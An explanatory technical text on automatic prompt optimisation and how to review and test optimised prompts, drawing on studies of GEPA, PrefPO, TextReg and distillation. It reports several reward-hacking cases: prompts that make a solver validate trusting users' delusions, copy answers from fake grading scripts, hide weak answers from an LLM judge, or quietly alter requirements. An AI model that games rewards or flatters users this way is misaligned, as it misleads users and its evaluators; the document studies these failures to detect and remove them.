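- **Word Chain** asks for chains such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, in which each pair of neighbours comes from a familiar phrase. The model must also criticise its own chain. An LLM judge reads the criticism, so admitting to a weak link can cost points.

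The researchers then compared prompts and trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates. Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking strategy. On all three tasks, the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently.

In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models' reasoning only sometimes showed that they did not believe the user's idea, and it very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently. GEPA's prompt, by contrast, set out the whole procedure, in which the solver looked through the notes, classed the user as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer", and then debunked or validated the idea.

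Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks where a model can hack without reasoning first, which put written reasoning at a disadvantage in the comparison. They note that cheating on programming tasks, which takes planning, usually shows up in the reasoning. Their result is therefore strongest for quick judgements, such as how to answer a worried user or, probably, whether a short contract clause complies.

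### Removing the exploit

A language model then deleted the instructions that described the exploit and kept the rest, which the researchers call sanitising the prompt. The score on the faulty reward generally fell, while the score on what the researchers wanted rose and hacking became less frequent. The optimised prompts had contained useful advice as well as the exploit, and much of that advice survived.

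Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic way to shorten a prompt by removing the parts that add nothing to the reward. It removed sample replies and long instructions about bold type, tone and headings from the sycophancy prompt. The shortened prompt was mostly the test for sorting users and the answer to give each kind, so the exploit was much easier to see.

As a demonstration, they sanitised that shortened prompt as well, which left only two instructions. One was to say that there is no scientific evidence, citing things like psychology and stress, and the other was to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. These instructions suit the test because every user in it brings a false or speculative idea. But a user whose employer really was monitoring their laptop would get the same denial, so the prompt can still produce false answers after the exploit is removed.

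An exploit in the prompt can also show what to repair in the scorer. A reader would learn from the Hinted MMLU prompt to remove the hints from the questions, and from the Word Chain prompt to hide the model's commentary from the judge. If the contract company's lawyers find the renewal sentence, they should correct the ten wrong labels, or the next search may well produce the sentence again.

### What an optimised prompt can leave out

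An optimised prompt does not have to describe behaviour that the solver already had before the search. In an early version of Word Chain, the solver was supposed to assess each phrase with "a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimisation. Because the solver already behaved in the way the reward favoured, the optimised prompt did not need to mention the exploit. The researchers fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The contract company could have a similar problem if its solver already accepted automatic renewal because the term is common in ordinary contracts. No sentence in the prompt would reveal this, so the lawyers would have to find it in the outputs.

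Sanitising also left phrases that indirectly encouraged hacking. In Hinted MMLU, some hints were fake programs that seemed to grade the answer. A prompt that described the solver as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the solver copy the answer from such a program more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a line recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the solver support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Examples of the bad behaviour had a similar effect. Hacking was less common than under the full prompt, but it did not disappear. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would probably notice such oddities, but this is a guess, because a model did the sanitising in their experiments.

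The optimised prompts were readable, but in two of the three tasks none achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing GEPA some of the trained model's attempts narrowed the gap, even when the model's reasoning was left out. People can use this method to investigate a model they have already trained, because the resulting prompt may describe part of what the model learned. But if the prompt achieves less reward than the model, it may leave out some of the model's strategy.

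### Prompts whose wording does not explain their effect

Older optimisers produced text that no reader could have checked in this way, such as RLPrompt's ungrammatical prompts. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi and colleagues, 2022) showed that soft prompts, the strings of trained numbers described earlier, can be trained to do one task well even when the words closest to their numbers describe a different or contradictory task. Translating a soft prompt into words can therefore mislead the reader. This concern applies less to GEPA's prompts, because the solver reads the same words as the person checking them.

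An optimised prompt can be puzzling even when it is in ordinary English. Battle and Gollapudi reported in 2024 that an optimiser's best prompt for Llama 2 70B on a set of school mathematics problems was written in the style of *Star Trek*, with a starship plotting a course through turbulence. A reader would not guess that this prompt helps with arithmetic.

Biddulph and Carroll never got a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they do not expect one unless somebody trains the reflector to write that way. Someone reviewing a prompt from a current optimiser is more likely to encounter a clear, plausible sentence that is false than a prompt they cannot interpret. Model-written training data can be harder to check than prompts because it can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text, as a later section explains.

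### False claims in readable prompts

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* reproduces several such sentences. In its experiments, a "sender" model sees a short string of letters and describes it in a message made of only two symbols. A "receiver" model from another company reads the message and picks the string from a list. The only feedback either model gets is whether the choice was right. GEPA rewrites each model's prompt separately.

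With four-letter strings and 12-symbol messages, the two models developed a code in which three symbols stood for each letter. On new strings the receiver was right 90.6% of the time, compared with the 58.9% it could have reached just by matching patterns of repeated letters. Anyone who saw only the messages would have had to break the code, but both prompts contained the full table. The researchers point out that people can read and audit the code in the prompts, so the experiment supports the case for reading prompts.

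However, the receiver's prompt also included a warning that the table had given at least one wrong answer. Its example was the message "mmmmgmgggmgg", which stood for "xjbk" but which the table supposedly decoded as something else. Splitting the message into threes gives mmm, mgm, ggg and mgg, which the table lists as x, j, b and k. The warning was therefore wrong, and anyone could have checked it in less than a minute.

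A harder version had three-letter strings, six possible letters and only eight symbols per message, so three symbols per letter would not fit. One solution is to read the string as a number in base 6 and write that number in binary. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflector, only one of ten receivers learned the whole rule, and it was right on 87.8% of new strings. The other nine learned part of it and averaged 14.1%, compared with 5% for guessing. One of those nine receivers' prompts split the message into groups of three, three and two symbols, a rule marked "verified from history". The table in the successful prompt was also marked "VERIFIED", so a reader could not use the word to tell a right rule from a wrong one.

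False explanations of failure had mixed effects. While GEPA was tuning the senders, the receiver was still close to guessing, so even correct messages usually scored zero. After the first rewrite, one sender's prompt contained the base-6 rule. The reflector then treated the zeros as evidence against the rule and banned it in the next rewrite, with the explanation that "the partner does not decode it". The new prompt recommended a fixed block of symbols for each letter instead, although the same prompt stated that full blocks would not fit.

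In another search, the reflector attributed all the zeros to badly assembled messages and instructed the sender to keep its base-6 rule. That explanation was almost certainly wrong, since most of the zeros must have come from the receiver, but like the false instruction in Web of Lies, it was useful. It helped preserve a correct rule, and the successful run later used this sender. Checking a prompt's claims can show that a sentence is false, but finding out whether the sentence helps requires running the solver without it.

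### Longer prompts and altered requirements

Checking every claim takes longer when the prompt is long, and some optimisers add a lot of text. *PrefPO* introduces an optimiser in which one model compares the outputs of two prompts and another rewrites the losing prompt. The researchers tested it on 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. The solver, GPT-4o, had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. Each request served as the prompt, and the optimiser had to reword it so that the solver met the requirements every time.

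| | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO told to make minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, compared with the original | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Requests met in all 20 attempts | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Prompts flagged as gaming the requirements | 86% | 37% | 31% |

TextGrad's longer prompts scored only two points higher than PrefPO's, well within the margin of error. For one request, prompts of 4,002, 350 and 302 characters all passed every time. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. Part of this difference is expected, because MIPROv2 adds few-shot examples, which share a format.

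The researchers use "gaming" to mean changes that make the requirements easier to pass in ways the user did not ask for. One of TextGrad's prompts turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65". Other changes cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original request allowed. It is debatable how bad this is, since an answer of 65 sentences does satisfy a request for at least 50, and a margin for error may be sensible when the solver counts badly. The same kind of change would be worse in a prompt for judging contracts. If the purchasing rules set a minimum liability cap of €1 million and the optimiser changed it to €1.2 million, the solver would reject some acceptable clauses. If no validation clause had a cap between the two figures, the score would stay the same.

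The gaming rates come from a single judge model, GPT-4.1, which voted three times on each prompt. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had touched. If those were all false alarms, and the judge made them equally often on optimised prompts and missed no real cases, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. The unanimous votes on most prompts show only that the judge was consistent. The researchers advise paying more attention to the differences between optimisers than to the rates, but even the differences may be inflated, since a longer prompt gives the judge more text to flag.

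Sixteen researchers and engineers at the company behind PrefPO rated a smaller sample of 20 prompts for quality rather than gaming, judging how readable, well specified and easy to maintain they were. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. The raters agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where chance would give 0. One reviewer's general impression of a prompt is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject it. Reviewers are more likely to agree on narrower questions, such as whether a particular sentence is true.

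### Comparing versions and marking sentences

A reviewer should start by comparing each version of the prompt with the next, line by line, from the one people wrote to the one the optimiser selected. Ordinary software can highlight the differences. The first rewrite usually changes the most, so the reviewer should read it in full. The comparison also shows what the optimiser removed, which someone who reads only the finished prompt cannot see. In the production search that Wahi described, the harmful edit deleted correct tax rules.

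If the optimiser keeps a log, the reviewer can trace each new sentence to the cases that led to it. The contract company's lawyers would find that the renewal sentence first appeared in prompt D, after a batch with a single renewal clause. If they checked that clause against the purchasing rules, they would see that its label was wrong.

The reviewer then marks each sentence as a rule, a fact, an example or emphasis, because each type needs a different check. The sentences below are invented.

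| Mark | Sentence in a contract prompt | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Reject payment terms longer than 60 days." | Whether the purchasing rules contain it, with the same number |
| Fact | "Every clause contains enough information to decide." | Whether it is true of the clauses, including rare ones |
| Example | A supplier's clause with its answer and rationale | Whether the answer and the reasoning are right, and whether the clause is typical |
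| Emphasis | "This is CRITICAL. Read the clause twice." | Whether removing it changes the results |

Some sentences need two marks, such as "Automatic renewal is acceptable", which is worded as a fact but works as a rule. Explanations of earlier failures count as facts because they can be wrong, and a wrong one can lead the solver to drop a good method. Words such as "verified" and "confirmed" are only emphasis unless the reviewer can find the evidence. A sentence that seems to fit none of the marks deserves a closer look. An example is the sentence that describes the solver as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script.

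A model can do a first review of a long prompt, but somebody should check its work. Gong and Wen had GPT-4o score prompts on 12 qualities, including clarity and irrelevant material, and compared the scores with simple measurements of the text, such as word counts. They found only seven of the 19 correlations they expected. They considered the scores good enough for broad comparisons, but a reviewer deciding whether to keep a sentence needs more precision.

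### Checking the facts

The reviewer needs a source from outside the search to check each claim. Whether automatic renewal is acceptable has to be checked against the purchasing rules, because the sentence about it came from the contract company's labels. To check a claim about the data, such as that every clause contains enough information, the reviewer needs to read clauses and look for exceptions. If the prompt includes a calculation or a code, the reviewer can work through an example by hand.

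If nobody can find a source for a rule, a lawyer should decide whether the company wants it. Occasionally the rule will describe something the lawyers have always done but never written down, and they can add it to the purchasing rules. If they don't recognise the rule, it should be removed from the prompt, even if it raises the score.

### Deleting one section at a time

When an optimiser has changed several things at once, the reviewer cannot tell from the score alone what each part of the prompt does. They can find out by deleting one section, scoring the prompt again, and restoring the section before deleting the next. Melcer and colleagues used this method to isolate the false instruction in Web of Lies. Biddulph and Carroll's automatic shortening has a similar purpose.

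The table shows what this would look like for prompt D on the 40 validation clauses, assuming that each sentence affects the solver independently.

| Sentence removed | Answers that match the labels | Answers that follow the purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 34 |
| Limit on payment terms | 36 | 32 |
| Minimum liability cap | 34 | 30 |
| Automatic renewal is acceptable | 34 | 38 |

Removing either the true sentence about liability caps or the false one about renewal lowers the score by ten points. A reviewer who relied on the score would keep both, although the prompt is more accurate without the renewal sentence. Deletion tests measure a sentence's effect on the score, not its truth, so the reviewer should check the facts before running them.

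Small changes in the score mean little with so few clauses. If a deletion changes four results, all four will go the same way by chance 12.5% of the time, compared with about 3% for six results. Reading the clauses whose results changed is often more informative than the total score. If all four are about liability caps, the sentence on caps is very likely the reason. Repeating each test also helps, because the solver's answers may vary. Testing eight sections five times each on 40 clauses takes 1,600 rollouts, fewer than any of Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA searches used.

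If deleting a section does not change the score, the section may be useless, another part of the prompt may repeat it, or it may cover a case that the validation set lacks. To check for repetition, the reviewer can delete all the apparently useless sections together and score the prompt again. If none of the 40 clauses in the validation set concerns data breaches, removing the rule on data breaches will not affect the score, but the company will still need the rule when such a clause arrives. The lawyers should therefore keep any rule they have confirmed, whatever its effect on the score, and delete examples and emphasis that make no difference.

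The edited prompt then needs a final score on held-out cases that were not used in the deletion tests. Otherwise, a section that lists the answers to validation cases would look essential, because deleting it would lower the score more than deleting any real rule.

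## Testing an optimised prompt on cases it has not seen

Even a prompt that has passed a careful reading needs to be tested, and its score from the search is a poor guide to how well it works. The optimiser chose the prompt because it scored highest, so that score probably includes some good luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search scores seven equally good prompts on 24 validation cases. If scores on single cases have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.29$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a prompt's average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.06. Any one average is as likely to be too low as too high, but the optimiser keeps the highest of the seven. If their errors are independent, that one will be too high by about

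$$\kappa_7\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = 1.35 \times 0.06 \approx 0.08,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three prompts, 1.35 for seven and 1.87 for twenty. A search that had found nothing would therefore report a gain of 0.08. Fewer cases make this worse. In leaderboards that rank models, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about $\sqrt{2}$.

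In practice the errors are not independent, because the optimiser scores every prompt on the same cases. An easy sample raises all seven scores together. This shared error cannot affect which prompt wins, and it cancels out when the winner is compared with the starting prompt. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' errors, the expected overstatement of the gain falls to

$$\kappa_k\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}},$$

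which is about 0.057 in the example when $\rho$ is 0.5.

Real differences between the prompts reduce it further, since the winner is then partly better and only partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If $e$ is the standard error left after removing the shared part, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompts' true quality, the overstatement is

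$$\kappa_k\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With $s$ equal to $e$, the example gives 0.04, and half of the winner's apparent lead over the average prompt is real. The formula applies only to a single choice on fresh cases. Most optimisers reuse their validation set for many rounds, so a prompt that won by luck can become the parent of later ones.

### How much of a validation gain is real

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement by running GEPA with a small Qwen model as the solver and also scoring its prompts on 600 held-out cases. With only 16 validation cases, the reported gain on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, was 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On a second sorting task, which used bank customers' questions, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the prompt did 0.9 points worse on the held-out cases. When GEPA started again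 from its own best prompts, the reported gain was another 25 points on each of the two sorting tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

With 256 validation cases, the reported and real gains from the original starting prompts differed by at most three points. The larger set did not help GEPA find better prompts, because scoring each candidate used more of the budget. In longer runs, GEPA collected 91 prompts with the small set and nine with the large one. The larger set did help MIPROv2, which chooses from a mostly fixed pool of instructions. Its held-out gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 cases and 11.4 with 256.

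A team can estimate how large a gain luck alone might produce. Giummarra and colleagues took the difference in score between the winning and starting prompts on each validation case, then subtracted the average from each difference so that they averaged zero. They flipped the signs at random and took the new average, once for each prompt the search had tried, and kept the highest result. They repeated this procedure 20,000 times to get the range of gains to expect from luck. The table shows four searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the solver, in points of each search's own score.

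| Search | Prompts tried | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

Two of the searches had reported gains of 6.0 points, but only GEPA's was larger than luck would easily explain, and only GEPA's carried over to the test. SkillOpt's gain of 15.6 points with Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, described earlier, also looks too large for luck, but it became a loss on the test, so the size of a gain is not always a reliable guide to whether it will carry over. In that search, the starting skill file scored 62.0 on the validation questions, while the plain starting prompt scored 82.2 on the test. With 100 validation questions,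 a gap that wide suggests that the two evaluations differed in more than their questions.

If the same data is used to choose the winning prompt and to measure its gain, the measurement is biased even when every round uses new data. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) optimised the prompt of a mental health chatbot in eight cycles. Each cycle compared up to three new prompts with the current one on real users and kept the prompt that most increased the share of users who returned the next day. Multiplying the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%.

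To correct for luck, the researchers moved each gain towards the average effect of all 19 prompts they had tried, which was 1.02%. A gain with standard error $s_i$ kept only a fraction

$$b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

of its distance from that average, where $\tau$ is the estimated spread of the true effects, 1.88 points. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00, so it kept 12% of the distance, and its estimate fell to 1.63%. The corrected total was 13.2%, less than half the original figure.

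### A research agent tested on new topics

An optimiser that reads training cases can also copy their answers into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, designed a test to separate copied answers from useful advice. Their agent answers a question by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. It has one prompt for the model that plans and writes the report and another for the model that searches. A report with a wrong answer scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly.

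All questions from the same family of articles went into the same set, so no topic appeared in more than one. The training and validation sets had 24 questions each, and the test set had 500 questions on 254 topics. GEPA produced seven candidates, including the starting one, in 240 rollouts. The best candidate raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202, and the test score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more searches with different random seeds had validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147 and test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. All three searches improved the test score, but on average the test gain was only half the validation gain.

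When the researchers read the winning prompt, they found that nearly half of its words belonged to an answer key, which copied out training questions with their answers and sources. The key began with the first edit that GEPA accepted. Tests gave little evidence that it explained the inflated validation score. On the 24 training questions themselves, where a copied answer should help most, the prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers did not change. On new questions about the training topics, it gained 0.071 where the key contained answers from the same articles and 0.154 where it did not. Some entries in the key did not match the recorded answers.

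It is plausible that the key did not raise scores, but 24 questions are too few to prove it. If scores varied as much as they did on the main test, the 95% interval around 0.090 runs from about −0.04 to 0.22. The agent also answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly with the starting prompt, so there was little room for the key to help. A copied answer could help much more on a task where the solver cannot look the answer up.

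Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between validation and test scores to luck, because they chose among several prompts using few cases and a noisy judge. They did not check this with a larger validation set, but luck could roughly explain a gap of this size. The gap in the main run was 0.123. Choosing the best of seven prompts could account for up to about 0.08, and even without that selection, a gain measured on 24 cases has a standard error of about 0.065. When the researchers scored the validation cases again, the starting prompt got 21 right and the best prompt got 24. Since a wrong answer scores zero, those three questions could move the average by about 0.1.

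### What made the agent's gain carry over

GEPA's reflector normally received a comment on each part of the score, for example that a citation did not support its claim. In a further experiment, Lumer and colleagues changed how the judge scored and what the reflector read. They ran two searches for each version of this setup and tested all the resulting prompts on the same 120 new questions with one judge.

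| Scoring and feedback during the search | Validation gain | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine scores, with comments on each part | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Coarse scores, with comments | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Fine scores, each repeated three times, with comments | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One overall number, no separate comments | 0.040 | −0.021 |

A reflector given only a score, without comments, has to infer what went wrong. One of the two searches run this way found no edit worth accepting, so the negative average comes largely from the other. It is plausible that removing the comments hurts, but two searches are too few to estimate by how much. Repeated scoring did not improve the prompts, though it made the results of the two searches more similar.

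Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompt without its answer key. This left general advice, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 test questions, the starting prompt scored 0.684, the shortened prompt 0.731 and the full prompt 0.767. The advice therefore recovered about 57% of the gain, though the intervals are wide enough that the true share could be almost anything. The researchers call the shortened prompt a hand-written baseline, but they made it by deleting text from the optimised prompt. The test shows that a person could have edited the prompt down, but gives little evidence about whether a person would have thought of the advice without the search.

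### Recoveries and regressions

An average can also hide what happened to individual cases. A new prompt that corrects ten answers and breaks eight has the same net effect as one that corrects two and breaks none. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts both kinds of change. If $R$ is the number of answers that went from wrong to right and $G$ the number that went from right to wrong, then

$$\text{net change} = R - G, \qquad \text{churn} = R + G.$$

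The researchers optimised prompts for two small OpenAI models on five benchmarks. These are some of the changes on held-out cases.

| Task and solver | Test cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
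| Protecting private information, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |

On the hearsay task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy barely changed, but more than a third of its results did. Nine answers that were correct under the old prompt became wrong under the new one. The strength of the evidence for an improvement depends on how many results changed in each direction, because cases with unchanged results favour neither prompt. A split of seven changes to six is consistent with chance. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as twelve to two would happen only about 1% of the time.

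Some churn comes from the solver giving different answers to the same prompt. When the researchers ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 instruction-following cases, only one result changed, so most of the churn on that task probably came from the new wording. They did not report such a repeat for the hearsay task.

Across 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, validation accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points and test accuracy by 5.2. From the second round on, the optimiser could read the validation cases used to choose a prompt, so the gap may reflect some fitting to those cases as well as luck. Such fitting had a large effect in a separate experiment on hearsay, where accuracy on the 64 test cases was 73.4% when they were hidden from the optimiser and 95.3% when it received them as feedback.

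### How prompts collect narrow rules

A reflector usually sees a few failures at a time, and the simplest repair is a new sentence about those failures. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, give an example from a task about counting objects. A broad rule tells the solver to list every item before giving the total, while a narrow one tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables. The narrow rule may fix the training case and do nothing for almost every other. Fu and colleagues describe the waste in a prompt $p$ as

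$$I(p) = \text{length of } p \times \big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big),$$

where $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. Nobody can measure that share directly, so their optimiser, TextReg, has a model judge whether each edit makes the rules narrower. TextReg ignores feedback that seems to concern only one case, keeps a list of advice that recurs, and asks for a more general or shorter rewrite when a prompt has become narrower or grown by more than 20%.

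One experiment compared TextReg with TextGrad on logic puzzles, using puzzles with three objects for training and versions with seven for testing. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and reached 47.0%. Prompt length was only part of the reason, since another optimiser produced even shorter prompts than TextReg but reached 43.9%.

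SAGE, the optimiser that Zhu and colleagues used on the chatbot, can make a prompt keep growing. A group of agents runs code to find patterns in the solver's errors and then writes new prompts. The writing agent is told to add specific "if X then Y" rules and to keep every existing rule. On a task of labelling figures in financial reports, the prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens, mostly rules for telling similar labels apart. SAGE had the highest training accuracy of the three search methods in the study, but its test accuracy was 76.5%, slightly below the 77.5% of a simple random search whose prompts stayed near 3,000 tokens. The extra 9,000 tokens did not improve accuracy on new cases and would have taken someone a long time to check.

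Automatically removing narrow rules risks losing some that are needed. The contract company's minimum liability cap applies to few clauses, and a rule on data breaches applies to even fewer. TextReg might discard feedback about either if it came up only once.

### Why some studies find little overfitting

Some of the disagreement comes from using "overfitting" for two different problems. The first is a validation score that is far too high, which can happen even when the new prompt is better than the old one, as in two of the three searches by Lumer and colleagues. The second is a new prompt that does worse than the old one on new cases. Studies that look only for the second problem will find less overfitting. Melcer and colleagues, for example, found little sign that prompts had absorbed even wrong training answers.

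The size of the validation set also matters, as the gap of at most three points with 256 cases suggests. So does the room for improvement. On the multiple-choice exams in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the average gain was 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on test. On the other tasks, it was 15.0 points on validation and 8.9 on test.

Test cases that closely resemble the training cases can hide narrow rules. On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored 92.2% on one kind and 89.8% on the other, compared with 91.0% and 84.5% for the starting prompts. They also did better than TextReg's. The loss appeared only when Fu and colleagues moved to seven objects, but they also changed the solver, so the harder puzzles may not be the only reason. A company whose contracts all follow the same few templates may not need its prompt to work on anything else, though that could change when it signs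 up a new supplier.

### A test protocol

The contract company could test its prompt in these steps.

1. Split the clauses by supplier, so that no supplier's wording appears in more than one set. The purchasing rules should appear in all three, because the company needs the prompt to apply the same rules to new wording.
2. Have a second lawyer label the test clauses from the purchasing rules, without seeing the first lawyer's labels. Otherwise the test may repeat the mistake about automatic renewal.
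3. Run the search three times with different random seeds, and use validation scores to decide which prompt to keep. Test the starting prompt and all three winners, and report every result. If the company chose the winner by its test score, that score would be biased too. With three equally good prompts that are right 80% of the time and 50 test clauses, the best would look up to five points too good.
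4. Where an LLM judge does the scoring, mark the old and new outputs again with a judge from another provider, and have people mark a sample. Lumer and colleagues did this on 12 questions with Claude Opus 4.8, which found a gain of 0.129 where the original judges found 0.069.
5. Measure something the search did not reward. In one of the chatbot's cycles, a new prompt had an acceptable effect on how many users returned, but the share of sycophantic messages rose from 2.7% to 13.8%, and a separate check kept it out of use.
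6. Run the old prompt twice to see how many answers change by themselves, then list every answer that the new prompt corrects or breaks.

Fifty clauses will give only a rough answer. If a share $q$ of the results changes and the net gain is $\Delta$, the standard error of the gain on $n$ clauses is $\sqrt{(q-\Delta^2)/n}$. If 20% of results change and the gain is five points, the standard error is 6.3 points with 50 clauses and 2.0 with 500. A small test is still much better than none. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused cases cut the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

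A company with few labelled cases can also use nested cross-validation, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes as a common way to keep choosing and testing separate. The company would divide its 100 clauses into five groups, run the whole search on four of them, test the result on the fifth, and repeat until each group had served as the test once. The average of the five test scores estimates how well the search tends to work. The company would then run the search once more on all the clauses to produce the prompt it uses.

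The list of changed answers is most useful when sorted by clause type. Suppose the company compares prompts C and D from the earlier example on 50 test clauses, using the second lawyer's labels.

| Type of clause | Test clauses | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Automatic renewal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything else | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 6 | 6 |

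The two prompts have the same accuracy, but D has learned one rule and lost another.

Rare types of clause need their own test cases. If one clause in 100 concerns a data breach, a random test set of 50 will contain none about 61% of the time. The company could collect 20 such clauses from old contracts, or have a lawyer write them, and report the results on them separately so that they do not distort the overall average. Even if the solver gets all 20 right, its true error rate on data breaches could still be as high as 14%, so a lawyer might keep checking those clauses by hand.

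## Training on model-written data that nobody has read

Once a prompt has passed its tests, a company may use it to produce training data. The prompted model answers thousands of new cases, a filter drops some answers, and the company trains a model on the rest. The trained model doesn't need the long prompt, so each call costs less. But if it learned an error that came from the prompt, that error is now in its weights and can't be removed by deleting a sentence.

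### Distilling a prompt into weights

Researchers call this context distillation, or prompt distillation. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains, the same model usually serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the prompt. If $c$ is the prompt, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the weights in training, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,\,c)}\big[-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big].$$

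The teacher answers the input $x$ with the prompt's help, and the student learns to give the same answer $y$ from $x$ alone. The idea dates from 2021. According to *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024), Askell and colleagues found that a long prompt could turn a raw language model into a moderately capable assistant, and that such a prompt can be distilled into a model.

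Suppose the contract company distils prompt D using 5,000 old clauses, 50 of them about automatic renewal. The teacher's prompt contains "Automatic renewal is acceptable" every time it answers. The student's training data doesn't include that sentence, only 50 renewal clauses marked compliant, and a small random sample of the data could easily miss them. Before distillation, the company could have fixed the error by deleting the sentence from the prompt. Now it also has to generate the answers again and retrain the student.

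Some methods also give the teacher the answer. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026), the teacher reads each question with its recorded answer, and the student sees only the question. This works well when the recorded answers are right, but the student learns any wrong answer as fact.

*Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024) also trains the student to write out the prompt and explain why its behaviour should follow from it. This is meant to help the student learn, but it might also give a reviewer something to read. The student could reproduce the prompt inaccurately, so keeping a copy of the original is safer.

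### Training on rationales that reached the right answer

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced a way to train a model on its own reasoning. It filters attempts by their final answers, as DSPy does for bootstrapped examples within a prompt, and goes on to change the weights:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. The filter keeps the attempts whose answer matches the label.
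3. For each question that the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale that leads there. The paper calls this rationalisation.
4. Training on both kinds of rationale produces a better model, which starts again from step 1.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the training loss as the average of $-\log \pi(a, S \mid q)$, where $\pi$ is the model, $q$ the question, $S$ the rationale and $a$ the answer. The model therefore learns to reproduce the rationale as well as the answer. When the answer is one word and the rationale is a paragraph, the filter has not checked most of this text.

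Suppose the company has 5,000 past decisions to train on, and the model reasons badly about 2,000 of the clauses. With two labels, the filter keeps about 4,000 rationales, of which 1,000 are faulty. That is a quarter, as with bootstrapped examples. Rationalisation then adds a rationale for each of the 1,000 clauses the model got wrong. If its reasoning about those clauses is still bad, 2,000 of the 5,000 rationales are faulty, the same 40% as with no filter. The STaR paper warns that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor rationales, and calls filtering them an open problem.

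How much harm faulty rationales do is uncertain. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, described earlier, making a quarter of the rationales in a training set wrong did not reduce accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026), however, reports that STaR often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether it is right. A plausible reason is that the filter selects only for right answers, so the model is never rewarded for well-placed doubt.

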